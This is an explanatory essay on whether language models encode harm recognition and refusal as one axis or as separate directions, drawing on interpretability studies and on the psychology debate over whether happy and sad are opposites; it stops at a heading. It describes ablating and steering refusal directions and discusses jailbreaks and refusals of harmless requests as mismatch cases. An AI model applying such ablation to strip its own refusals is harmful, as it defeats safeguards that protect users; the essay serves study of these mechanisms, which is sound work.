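# Do language models represent harm recognition and compliance as one axis or as separate dimensions?

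## What it would mean for harm recognition and compliance to be one axis

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse requests that could lead to harm. It will explain how to make a cake, for example, but will usually refuse to explain how to make a bomb.

That refusal raises two questions. The first is whether the model registers harm, meaning that its internal state differs consistently between harmful and harmless requests. The second is whether the model declines. The answers usually match because training rewards models for refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. If harm recognition and compliance are opposite ends of a single axis, the model complies less the more harm it registers. Some psychologists have held that good and bad feelings are related in this way. Alternatively, the model may represent a judgment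 of harm and a decision to refuse separately, even though the two tend to change together.

The difference matters most when a jailbreak prompt gets a model to answer a harmful request, or when a model refuses a harmless one. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that when a model answers a harmful request, tests of behaviour cannot show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and still did not refuse. If recognition and compliance were one axis, these would be the same failure.

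### Vectors, directions and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, at each of its layers, it holds a list of numbers, the activation:

h = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) gives the list's length, n, as 1,536 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 for one with 14 billion.

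As a token's activation passes up through the layers, each layer adds to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer l does this:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here aₗ comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and mₗ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. The running total is the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, a researcher can split the total into each module's contribution.

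Most work on refusal assumes that a property such as harmfulness corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving along a line means more or less of the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples. The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher averages the activations of one group of prompts, A, and subtracts the average for another group, B:

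r = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

A linear probe reaches a direction by another route. From labelled prompts it learns a weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant b, and it then turns any activation into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The usual score for a probe is its AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher p than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

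Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, whatever their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

The last two tools change the model's activations while it runs. Ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along a direction, with r̂ standing for r scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

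Steering adds the direction, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αr

If ablating a direction removes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction was necessary for the behaviour. If steering along the direction produces the behaviour, the direction was enough to produce it.

### Four candidate structures

If harm recognition and compliance are one axis, its high end represents harm and refusal, and its low end represents harmlessness and compliance. Each request has a single position on the axis, and the model refuses when that position passes some cut-off. The model answers a harmful request only if it places the request too low, and refuses a harmless one only if it places the request too high. A request cannot score high for harm and low for refusal, because one position determines both.

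At the other extreme, harm recognition and compliance would be two independent dimensions, and the harm reading would carry no information about the refusal reading. If half of all requests were harmful and the model refused half of all requests, each of the four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered would make up a quarter of the total. No working chat model is like this, since such a model would refuse harmless requests as often as harmful ones.

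Two correlated dimensions are more plausible. Training could make harm recognition and refusal rise together without either causing the other, as height and shoe size do. Mismatches would be rare, but when one occurred, the harm reading would match whether the request was harmful, and the refusal reading would match whether the model refused.

Harm recognition and compliance may also form a sequence, in which the model first recognizes harm and later computation turns that recognition into a refusal. Weng and colleagues frame their work this way. Either step can fail, so each kind of mismatch has two possible causes.

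| Structure | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bipolar axis | High on the axis | Below the cut-off: the model missed much of the harm | Above the cut-off: the model misread the request as harmful | Low on the axis |
| Two independent dimensions | Both readings high, no more often than chance | Harm high, refusal low, as often as chance | Harm low, refusal high, as often as chance | Both readings low, no more often than chance |
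| Two correlated dimensions | Both high, common | Harm high, refusal low, rare | Harm low, refusal high, rare | Both low, common |
| Recognition feeds refusal | Both high, common | Either harm went unregistered and both are low, or harm is high and produced no refusal | Either a false alarm made both high, or something other than harm set off the refusal | Both low, common |

The two structures differ in where the activations lie for harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Counting the four kinds of case can't distinguish the structures, because a model with a single axis will also produce these mixed cases. A person assigns the label "harmful", and the model's internal classification can differ from that label.

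Correlated dimensions and a sequence are still hard to tell apart, because both allow a high harm reading alongside a low refusal reading. An intervention can distinguish them. In a sequence, raising the harm reading should also raise refusal, but raising refusal should not change the harm reading. If the dimensions are merely correlated, changing one should not affect the other. On a single axis, changing either reading changes both.

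### Why the usual comparison cannot decide

A model with only two numbers in each activation is enough to show the difficulty. Let harm add the vector (1,0) and let refusal add (0,1). The four cases then sit at the corners of a square:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| Harmless | (0,1) | (0,0) |

The usual comparison sets harmful prompts, nearly all of which the model refuses, against harmless prompts, nearly all of which it answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to find one direction that turns refusal on and off. In the toy model, the difference in means is (1,1) − (0,0) = (1,1), which has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both the harm vector and the refusal vector. A model with only one axis, running along (1,1), would give the same difference in means.

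Interventions with this vector do not show whether the model has one axis or two, because they would work equally well in either case. Ablating (1,1) from a refused harmful prompt leaves (0,0), which removes both the refusal and the harm recognition. Adding (1,1) to a harmless prompt that the model had answered produces a refusal.

A probe that learned the direction (1,1) would also appear to work well. It would give refused harmful prompts a score of 2, both mixed cases 1, and answered harmless prompts 0. On the two ordinary cases, its AUC would be 1. With equal numbers of all four cases, its AUC would be 0.875 for detecting harm and 0.875 for detecting refusal, so a researcher could present it as a good detector of either. On the mixed cases alone, its AUC would be 0.5, which is chance.

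The mixed cases let researchers recover the two vectors. Comparing refused with answered harmful prompts holds harm fixed and gives (1,1) − (1,0) = (0,1), the refusal vector. Comparing answered harmful with answered harmless prompts gives (1,0) − (0,0) = (1,0), the harm vector. The cosine between them is 0. In a model with one axis, the answered harmful prompts might sit at (0.3,0.3), because the model represented only some of their harm. The same comparisons would then give (0.7,0.7) and (0.3,0.3), and their cosine would be 1. The design can therefore distinguish the two structures if researchers can find enough prompts of the mixed kinds.

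Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, built their study on these four cases. They located the clusters formed by refused harmful prompts and by answered harmless prompts, then checked which cluster each of the other two cases falls into. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for steering models towards safer replies, uses only the two harmful cases. It computes a refusal vector by subtracting the average for harmful prompts the model answered from the average for those it refused.

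In practice, the harmful requests that a model answers are not a random sample of harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice of the kind a professional might give. A set of answered harmful prompts will therefore lean towards certain topics, and probably towards milder harm. If such prompts had an average harm reading of 0.6 in the toy model, the comparison would give (1,1) − (0.6,0) = (0.4,1). That vector has cosine 0.93 with refusal and 0.37 with harm, so it is a much better estimate of the refusal vector than (1,1), but it still includes some harm.

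### Reading, angle and behaviour

Claims that harm and refusal are separate rest on three kinds of evidence, none of which implies the others. A researcher may show that a probe can predict a property from activations, that two directions differ, or that changing one property changes what the model does.

A probe can successfully read information from an activation even if no later layer uses that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing what a probe had found and measuring how the model's performance changed. How well a probe could read a property was uncorrelated with how much the task depended on it.

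Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and used a second network to break the activations into many small components. When they ablated components that weighed heavily in the probe but to which the model's output was not especially sensitive, 6% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Ablating the same number of components that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped up to 27%, and ablating random components flipped 1%.

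A model can also use a property that probes can barely read, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that the model does not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the objects affected the model's answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. The reverse held in the final layer, where probes read the count accurately but changing those activations had no effect on the answer.

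A cosine near 0 between the harm and refusal vectors does not show that harm plays no part in refusal. Suppose that a later layer of the toy model copies the harm coordinate into the refusal coordinate, turning (1,0) into (1,1). The two vectors still have a cosine of 0, but removing harm before that layer also removes the refusal. This is a simple example of the sequence structure.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed something similar in real models. They found a second refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, yet ablating either one weakened the activations' expression of the other in the later layers. They propose a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that steering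 along refusal directions at clearly different angles has the same effect, so that together they act like a single control.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. The typical size of their cosine is about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, or 0.014 when n is 5,120. A low cosine is therefore normal for unrelated directions, and a cosine of 0.2 may reflect a real overlap. The cosine also depends on where it is measured. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar at around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. A single cosine reported without its layer and token position is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

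Behavioural evidence addresses the question most directly, but it needs controls, because steering a model strongly enough in any direction can disturb its output. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's judgments and, at first, 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In a rerun on Llama that matched the steering strength and added a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none.

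A null result after ablation is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another route. They add that successful steering shows causal influence but doesn't explain the mechanism, because one intervention can affect several properties at once. For example, steering along the vector (1,1) changes both coordinates.

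### How many dimensions a mismatch requires

A model that labels a request harmful and then answers it could still represent harm recognition and compliance as one axis. Suppose it has one internal quantity with two cut-offs: it labels a request harmful above 0.4 and refuses it above 0.6. It would then label a request at 0.5 harmful but still answer it. However, it could not refuse a request it labels harmless, because that request would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. Ruling out a single axis therefore requires both kinds of mismatch, and cut-offs that stay the same from one prompt to the next.

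Psychologists have turned this reasoning into a method called state-trace analysis, which plots one measure against another across many conditions. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that if a single hidden quantity drives both measures, the points must fall on one line, whereas two separate processes will usually scatter them off it. The line may be curved, because the method assumes only that each measure never reverses direction as the hidden quantity grows. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* warns that points off the line could mean that this assumption was wrong. An ordinary dissociation, where some factor changes one measure but not the other, is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one dimension, according to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, a study of how people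 infer the thoughts and feelings of others.

### Whether compliance is the low end of refusal

So far "refused" and "answered" have been the only two outcomes, which makes compliance the absence of refusal. This assumes that the two are opposite ends of one axis, and researchers often build that assumption into how they score replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* counted 17% of replies as full compliance and 4% as partial, and some of the refusals offered the user an alternative or carried one out. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), by contrast, had an AI judge mark each reply as a refusal or not. Its instructions count a reply that redirects the user to a safe alternative as a refusal, and a partial answer that includes harmful details as compliance, so its scores can't distinguish these replies from outright refusals and full answers.

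Scores taken from inside the model can rest on the same assumption. Weng and colleagues measure support for refusal as the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of words that typically begin a refusal, divided by the probability of words that typically begin a compliant answer. A model that gives refusal words a probability of 60% and compliance words 30% gets the same score as one that gives them 6% and 3%, although the second model will most likely begin with some other word. The score tracks which way a layer pushes the reply, as intended, but it cannot show whether refusal and compliance are opposites, because it keeps only the ratio between them.

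Arditi and colleagues scored replies in two ways. One score checks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other uses a separate model to judge whether the content is unsafe. A garbled reply to a harmful request can count as a non-refusal on the first score and as safe on the second, even though it doesn't really comply with the request.

The definition of refusal is also unsettled. A reader of the LessWrong post by Zhao and colleagues asked whether answering "No" to a question is really a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that their refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that express refusal. They left open whether models represent declining to answer as a concept at all.

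## How rating scales can make opposite feelings look independent

Psychologists have had a similar argument for decades about whether feeling good and feeling bad are opposite ends of one axis or two separate dimensions. Most of their evidence comes from questionnaires in which people rate how happy and how sad they feel. Researchers then calculate the correlation between the two ratings. A correlation of −1 means that the ratings fall on a straight line, with one decreasing as the other increases, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If happiness and sadness are opposites, one would expect a correlation close to −1. Researchers often found much weaker correlations, and many concluded that the two feelings were independent.

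### How independence became the standard view

Wilhelm Wundt, one of the first experimental psychologists, described feelings in terms of bipolar axes. Vincent Nowlis and Norman Bradburn expected mood questionnaires to confirm this when they began using them in the 1950s and 1960s. They found instead that how happy people were did not predict how sad they were, even at the same moment, as Feldman Barrett and Russell (1998) recount in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*. ("Affect" is the psychologists' word for feelings and moods.)

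In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen published an influential model of mood with two independent dimensions, which they named Positive Affect and Negative Affect. Three years later they and Lee Anna Clark published a questionnaire to measure them, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS. It lists ten positive and ten negative adjectives, and people rate how strongly each one applies. The two totals are nearly uncorrelated. By 1997 Watson and Clark were calling the weak correlation between pleasant and unpleasant feelings a fundamental principle of measurement. *On the Psychometric Principles of Affect*, by Carroll, Yik and colleagues, disputed that claim.

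Researchers who used separate scales often subtracted the negative total from the positive one, which, contrary to the theory, treats the two as a single axis. Feldman Barrett and Russell give the example of a 1996 paper that Tellegen himself co-wrote.

### What measurement error does to a correlation

The correlation that a researcher calculates is between ratings, and ratings are imperfect records of feelings. People misread items, tick the wrong box or hesitate between a 3 and a 4. Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how much such random error weakens a correlation:

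observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.7, perfect opposites will correlate at −0.7 instead of −1, because the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by that square root gives an estimate of the true one. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation.

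It cannot remove systematic error. Some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked about, which pushes their happiness and sadness scores up together. Suppose that a happiness rating is T + A + e and a sadness rating is −T + A + e′. Here T is the person's position on a single axis, A is the habit of giving high ratings, and e and e′ are random slips. All four vary independently. If T has a variance of 1 and the other three have variances of 0.4, then:

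- the covariance of the two ratings is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6
- the variance of each rating is 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8
- the correlation is −0.6 / 1.8 = −0.33

The habit is stable, so it counts towards reliability, which is 1.4 / 1.8 = 0.78. Correcting for attenuation gives −0.33 / 0.78 = −0.43, still far from the true value of −1.

Donald Green, Susan Goldman and Peter Salovey addressed both kinds of error in their 1993 paper *Measurement Error Masks Bipolarity in Affect Ratings*. They measured the same feelings with several response formats so that they could separate the effects of each format from what all the formats had in common. They then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states in advance which ratings reflect which hidden quantity, and a program finds the strengths of those links that best reproduce the observed correlations. The program also estimates the correlation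 between the hidden quantities, known as the latent correlation.

In one case the observed correlation between happiness and sadness was −0.25 and the latent correlation was −0.84. *A premature consensus* (Rafaeli and Revelle, 2006) reports the −0.84 as the result of Green and colleagues' first study. Feldman Barrett and Russell call the example dramatic, and it shouldn't be taken as typical. For random error alone to turn −0.84 into −0.25, both scales would need reliabilities of about 0.3, which is very poor for a mood scale, so something besides random error probably contributed.

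Feldman Barrett and Russell repeated the design in three studies of students, with 129, 225 and 316 participants. The latent correlations between pleasant and unpleasant feelings were −0.92, −0.93 and −0.93. In the second study, allowing for systematic as well as random error improved the model's fit but left the estimate at −0.93. The observed correlations were already strong, averaging −0.78 in the second study and −0.74 in the third. With well-chosen items, error therefore weakened the observed correlation much less than in Green and colleagues' example.

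### Why perfect opposites can correlate at −0.47

Russell and Carroll (1999) argued in *On the Bipolarity of Positive and Negative Affect* that the response format can keep the correlation between ratings of perfect opposites far from −1, even when the ratings contain no error. Their review set off a long exchange with Watson and Tellegen.

A bipolar format runs from "very sad" through neutral to "very happy". A unipolar format covers only one side, for example from "not at all happy" to "extremely happy", so that everyone who feels neutral or worse gives the same answer. Take five people spaced evenly along a single axis:

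| Position on the axis | Happiness rating | Sadness rating |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (very sad) | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (very happy) | 2 | 0 |

Happiness and sadness are exact opposites here, yet the two columns correlate at only −0.56. This is because correlation measures how close points lie to a straight line, and on a graph these five points form an L, with one arm along each axis. A happiness rating of 0 could mean the person is neutral, a little sad or miserable.

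The general result takes a few lines. Let X be a person's position on the axis, with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). People report only the part of X on the side that the question asks about:

P = max(X, 0) and N = max(−X, 0)

At least one of the two is always 0, so their product is always 0. Each has the same mean:

E(P) = E(N) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

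Cov(P, N) = 0 − 0.399² ≈ −0.159

The average of X² is 1, and half of it comes from each side, so E(P²) = 0.5. The variance is therefore:

Var(P) = Var(N) = 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

r = −0.159 / 0.341 ≈ −0.47

The exact correlation is −1/(π − 1), or about −0.467. If each scale also has a reliability of 0.7, the attenuation formula gives −0.467 × 0.7 ≈ −0.33. A researcher who expected −1 and got −0.33 could easily report that happiness and sadness are nearly independent, even though the two scales measure opposite ends of the same quantity.

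The derivation applies beyond feelings. Suppose a language model had a single axis running from harm and refusal to harmlessness and compliance, with requests normally distributed around neutral. Suppose also that one score measured only how far a request fell on the harm side, and another only how far it fell on the compliance side. The two scores would correlate at −0.47 rather than −1, so that correlation would not be evidence for two dimensions.

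The figure of −0.47 depends on several assumptions. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity*, their reply to Watson and Tellegen, list them: the format is strictly unipolar, the ratings contain no error, and the feelings are normally distributed with their average at neutral. Barchard, Carroll and colleagues, in *Supplement A*, to their 2024 paper *Testing Bipolarity*, used simulations to see what happens when two scales divide the axis differently. All the pairs in this table are perfect opposites, and their ratings contain no error:

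| How the two scales cover the axis | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Half each | −0.47 |
| 25% and 75% | −0.43 |
| 10% and 90% | −0.36 |
| 40% each, with a gap in the middle | −0.33 |
| 80% each, overlapping in the middle | −0.88 |

The correlation between the ratings also depends on whether error enters before or after feelings are cut off at neutral. The figure of −0.33 for reliabilities of 0.7 assumes that people first cut their feeling off at neutral and then report it with random error. Barchard and colleagues also simulated error that changes the position on the axis before the cut. With a 40–60 split and enough error to weaken the underlying correlation from −1 to −0.71, the ratings correlated at −0.39, compared with the −0.33 predicted by multiplying by the attenuation factor.

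A bipolar format would avoid this problem, but it can't test whether feelings are bipolar, because someone who has to choose one point between "very sad" and "very happy" can't report being both or neither. Researchers therefore need unipolar scales for the test, but strictly unipolar scales cannot produce a correlation of −1. Russell and Carroll criticized nearly all earlier analyses for requiring both unipolar scales and a correlation of −1.

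The problem also affects factor analysis, which takes correlations as its input. Russell and Carroll report that when opposites are measured with strictly unipolar scales, a routine factor analysis produces too many dimensions. *The psychometrics of a bipolar valence activation model of self-reported affect* (Carroll, 2000) tested the argument on judgments of hot and cold as well as happy and sad. Hot and cold are a useful check because few people would claim they are independent. The bipolar model did well on both pairs.

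### How people read an ambiguous scale

Questionnaire scales are usually ambiguous. When a scale starts at "not at all happy", some people take the bottom to mean neutral and others take it to mean sad. In *How Do Respondents Construe Ambiguous Response Formats of Affect Items?*, Segura and González-Romá (2003) note that perfect opposites could then correlate anywhere from −0.467 to −1, depending on which reading people adopt. To find out which reading people use, they propose estimating where each answer option falls on the underlying scale. Russell and Carroll describe an earlier analysis of this kind by Watson and Tellegen, which found that the same format could work as a bipolar scale for "happy" and a unipolar one for "sad".

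A weak correlation doesn't rule out bipolarity, but a correlation in the predicted range doesn't establish it either. Barchard and Russell (2020), in *I'm Less and Less Happy until Finally I'm Sad*, work through an imaginary study of 400 people in which happiness and sadness correlate at −0.32. The scales have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and 30% of the happiness ratings and 60% of the sadness ratings are 0. After correction for unreliability, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.625 to −0.355. Perfect opposites with that many zeros would correlate at −0.54, which falls inside that interval. An underlying correlation of only −0.55 would fit the same data, so a study of this size could not distinguish perfect opposites from two moderately related feelings.

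Yik (2007), in *Culture, gender, and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, checked this on real data from 3,084 students in eight samples and five languages (English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean). Some psychologists had argued that people from East Asian cultures experience good and bad feelings as compatible, and one earlier study had found a positive correlation between them among Chinese women. Yik suspected that such results arose partly because many questions had asked about feelings over a month or in general. Students in seven samples therefore recalled one moment from the day before, such as just after breakfast, and answered every item about that moment. Those in the eighth sample rated their current mood.

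Each participant answered in three formats. In one, they rated a list of adjectives from "not at all" to "extremely", a format Yik classes as ambiguous but probably unipolar. In the other two, they rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I am happy", and how well such statements described them. Yik classes these as probably bipolar, presumably because disagreeing with "I am happy" is close to saying you are unhappy. If Russell and Carroll are right, the adjective format should give the weakest correlations between opposite feelings.

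They did in seven of the eight samples. The exception was Japan, where the adjectives gave −0.57 and the "describes me" statements −0.56. But the Japanese version of the "describes me" pleasure scale had a reliability of only 0.62. Applying the attenuation formula to Yik's figures moves the two correlations to −0.64 and −0.80, and the exception disappears. The first English sample shows the usual pattern:

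| Format | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | −0.55 | −0.65 |
| Agree or disagree | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| "Describes me" | −0.75 | −0.90 |

The last column corrects for random error, so random error can't explain the gap between the first row and the other two. The format effect therefore seems to be real, but it is smaller than the strict derivation allows. Across the eight samples, the corrected correlations for adjectives range from −0.64 to −0.84, and none is close to the derivation's −0.47. People apparently read the adjective scale as partly bipolar.

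When Yik combined the three formats in a confirmatory factor analysis, the latent correlations for the five languages ranged from −0.80 to −0.91. Yik counts any correlation between −0.47 and −1 as consistent with bipolarity, but that range is so wide that falling within it is weak evidence. The closeness of the correlations to −0.9 is better evidence. However, two of the three formats encourage respondents to read them as bipolar, and Russell and Carroll themselves argue that such formats push the correlation towards −1 whether or not the feelings are opposites.

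### Choosing items that are real opposites

Even after correction for measurement error, the correlation between the two PANAS scales is far from −1. Feldman Barrett and Russell cite three separate analyses that found latent correlations of −0.43, −0.44 and −0.58. They attribute this to the PANAS items not being opposites.

Feelings differ in arousal as well as pleasantness. (Psychologists usually call arousal "activation", which means something else in language models.) Excitement and calm are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and calm is low. Nervousness and boredom are both unpleasant and differ in the same way. Feldman Barrett and Russell map feelings with pleasantness on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical axis. Two feelings are opposites only if they lie directly across the centre from each other, at the same distance from it.

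"Excited" and "sad" are not exact opposites. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, so its opposite has to be unpleasant and correspondingly low in arousal, like boredom or sluggishness. Sadness is clearly unpleasant but only a little below the middle for arousal. A study that finds a weak correlation between "excited" and "sad" therefore has not tested whether pleasant and unpleasant are opposites.

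The positive PANAS items include "excited", "enthusiastic", "alert" and "inspired", and leave out "happy" and "contented". The negative items include "nervous", "jittery", "scared" and "upset", and leave out "sad" and "depressed". Roughly speaking, one scale measures pleasantness plus arousal and the other measures unpleasantness plus arousal. Let x be pleasantness and y arousal, independent of each other and each with a variance of 1. The covariance of the two scales is then:

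Cov(x + y, −x + y) = −Var(x) + Var(y) = −1 + 1 = 0

The opposed parts lower the correlation between the scales and the shared part raises it by the same amount, so the scales are uncorrelated even though pleasantness and unpleasantness, x and −x, are perfect opposites. Scores for harm recognition and compliance could hide an opposition in the same way if both also rose with a third property, such as the amount of detail in the model's reply.

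In Feldman Barrett and Russell's third study, the positive PANAS scale lay about 45° above the pleasant end of the map and the negative scale about 20° above the unpleasant end, so the two were about 115° apart instead of 180°. The correlation between two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which for 115° is −0.42, close to the lowest of the latent correlations above.

The labels added to the confusion. Feldman Barrett and Russell imagine one team that defines "Positive Affect" as contentment and calm, and another that defines "Negative Affect" as boredom and lethargy. A student who compared the two scales would find them uncorrelated and conclude that good and bad feelings are independent. The student would then find that the first team's "Positive Affect" is the opposite of the PANAS "Negative Affect" but is uncorrelated with the PANAS "Positive Affect".

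Yik describes a study in Japan that found a positive correlation between a group of good feelings ("proud", "superior" and "top of the world") and a group of bad ones ("ashamed", "guilty" and "indebted"). Yik suggests that Japanese respondents may regard pride and superiority as no more desirable than shame, in which case the two groups were not opposites for them.

The evidence still supports two dimensions of feeling rather than one, each of them bipolar. In the third study, pleasantness and arousal together explained 81% of the variance in the axis that runs through the positive PANAS scale and 90% in the axis that runs through the negative one. When Feldman Barrett and Russell reversed the analysis, the two PANAS axes explained 87% of the variance in pleasantness and 82% in arousal. Because each pair of axes explains the other about equally well, the statistics don't show which pair is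 more basic.

### The exchange with Watson and Tellegen

Tellegen, Watson and Clark first answered Green and colleagues in *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect* (1999). They accepted that happiness and sadness form a largely bipolar dimension, but maintained that Positive and Negative Affect, as they defined the terms, are relatively independent. In their reply, *In What Sense are Positive and Negative Affect Independent?* (1999), Green and Salovey agreed with most of this, but not with any suggestion that the commonly used scales are independent.

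Watson and Tellegen (1999), in *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect*, then responded to Russell and Carroll's review, conceding that a strictly unipolar format can hide the bipolarity of some pairs of feelings and that measurement error biases correlations in the same direction. They placed a bipolar dimension of happy versus unhappy feeling at the top of a three-level hierarchy of moods. They also renamed their two dimensions "positive activation" and "negative activation", so the names no longer suggested that the two were opposites.

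They argued that bipolarity was already plain in raw data from unipolar scales, not only after correction, and cited correlations between −0.53 and −0.78, with an average of −0.61. They also saw no need to switch to bipolar formats, because a statistic called the polychoric correlation could get around the problem. It treats each rating as a range on an underlying, normally distributed variable and estimates the correlation between the two variables instead of between the ratings. They defended ratings of mood over long periods, which Russell and Carroll had called less valid, and rejected parts of Russell's circular map of feelings.

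Russell and Carroll replied that the two sides now agreed on the main point and that most of the remaining disputes were over words. They were less willing to accept that Watson and Tellegen had never treated opposites as independent. They pointed out that a 1982 paper by Michael Zevon and Tellegen had cited Bradburn's findings as support.

Russell and Carroll argued that Watson and Tellegen's own figures showed why measurement error mattered, since the PANAS scales looked independent in the raw data but correlated at −0.43 to −0.58 once error was removed. They also explained why Watson and Tellegen had seen so little effect of response format. The effect is large for true opposites but shrinks as the underlying correlation approaches 0, so it is modest for scales like the PANAS, whose underlying correlation is about −0.4. The polychoric correlation would recover −1 from the P and N of the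 derivation, because the underlying curve there is normal. With real ratings, normality is an assumption, and Russell and Carroll warned that tests can refute it but never confirm it.

Russell and Carroll's most useful criticism was that no fixed cut-off can determine whether a correlation indicates bipolarity or independence. A researcher has to calculate the correlation that a one-axis model predicts for the particular items, format and amount of error, and compare the observed correlation with it. In 1994 Tellegen, Watson and Clark had proposed that values from −1 to −0.71 indicate bipolarity and values from −0.70 to 0 indicate independence, but five years later Watson and Tellegen presented an average of −0.61 as clear evidence of bipolarity.

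When ratings cover a long period, bipolarity predicts almost nothing about how they correlate. Suppose that one person has intense moods, half of them happy and half sad, while another is always close to neutral. Neither ever feels happy and sad at once, but the first has higher averages for both. Across many such people, average happiness and average sadness would correlate positively. Russell and Carroll conclude that any correlation between averages is compatible with bipolarity. The same would hold for a language model's average scores over a large set of prompts, which are weak evidence about whether two properties exclude each other on any one prompt.

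The theory predicts that on strictly unipolar scales, nobody will rate both happiness and sadness above zero at the same moment, so all the points should lie on the two arms of the L. Psychologists who doubted the new consensus, including Rafaeli and Revelle, later argued that even happiness and sadness are separable, and some looked for people who feel both at once.

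## The case that positive and negative feelings are separate

*Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) surveyed people at three moments likely to produce mixed feelings: the day students moved out of their dormitories, graduation day, and the end of *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father jokes to hide from his son that they are in a concentration camp.

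They borrowed their question format from Carroll and Russell, who held that happiness and sadness are opposite ends of one scale. The happiness item first asked "Do you feel happy?", and only people who answered yes then rated how happy they felt. The sadness item worked the same way. The yes-or-no step discourages people from reading the bottom of a happiness scale as sadness. Carroll and Russell had found that only 11% of people reported feeling both.

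| Situation | Felt both on an ordinary occasion | Felt both in the emotional situation |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 10% of 70 people going in | 44% of 107 people coming out |
| Moving out | 16% of 92 students in November | 54% of 100 students on the day |
| Graduation | 20% of 49 students in July | 50% of 66 students on the day |

Other pairs of opposite feelings showed no similar rise in the emotional situations, as they would have if people had simply been saying yes to everything. The share who felt both calm and tense was 9% before the film and 12% after it, and the share who felt both relaxed and stressed was lower on move-out day (20%) than on an ordinary day (38%). The exact percentages are less certain because they depended on question order. After the film, 54% reported feeling both happy and sad when "sad" came first, and 35% did when "happy" came first. On graduation day the order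 effect was reversed.

### Two processes behind one feeling

The study drew on the evaluative space model, which John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed in 1994. In this model, one process responds to things worth approaching, another responds to threats, and a person's feelings combine the two. The processes can move in opposite directions, one can change alone, or both can rise or fall together. Someone inclined to both approach and avoid something can't easily act, so the model predicts that mixed feelings will be unpleasant, unstable and usually brief.

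The model is therefore compatible with the fact that feelings look bipolar most of the time. If behaviour depends only on positivity minus negativity, a person at 5 on both will behave like a person at 0 on both, and a researcher who measures only behaviour will see a single axis. A language model's choice between refusing and answering could hide two separate internal dimensions in the same way.

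Larsen and colleagues cite an experiment on rats as support. When given a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine, the rats rapidly alternated between the facial movements of liking and disgust. But we would also expect them to alternate if only one reaction could occur at a time.

### The bipolar side's answer

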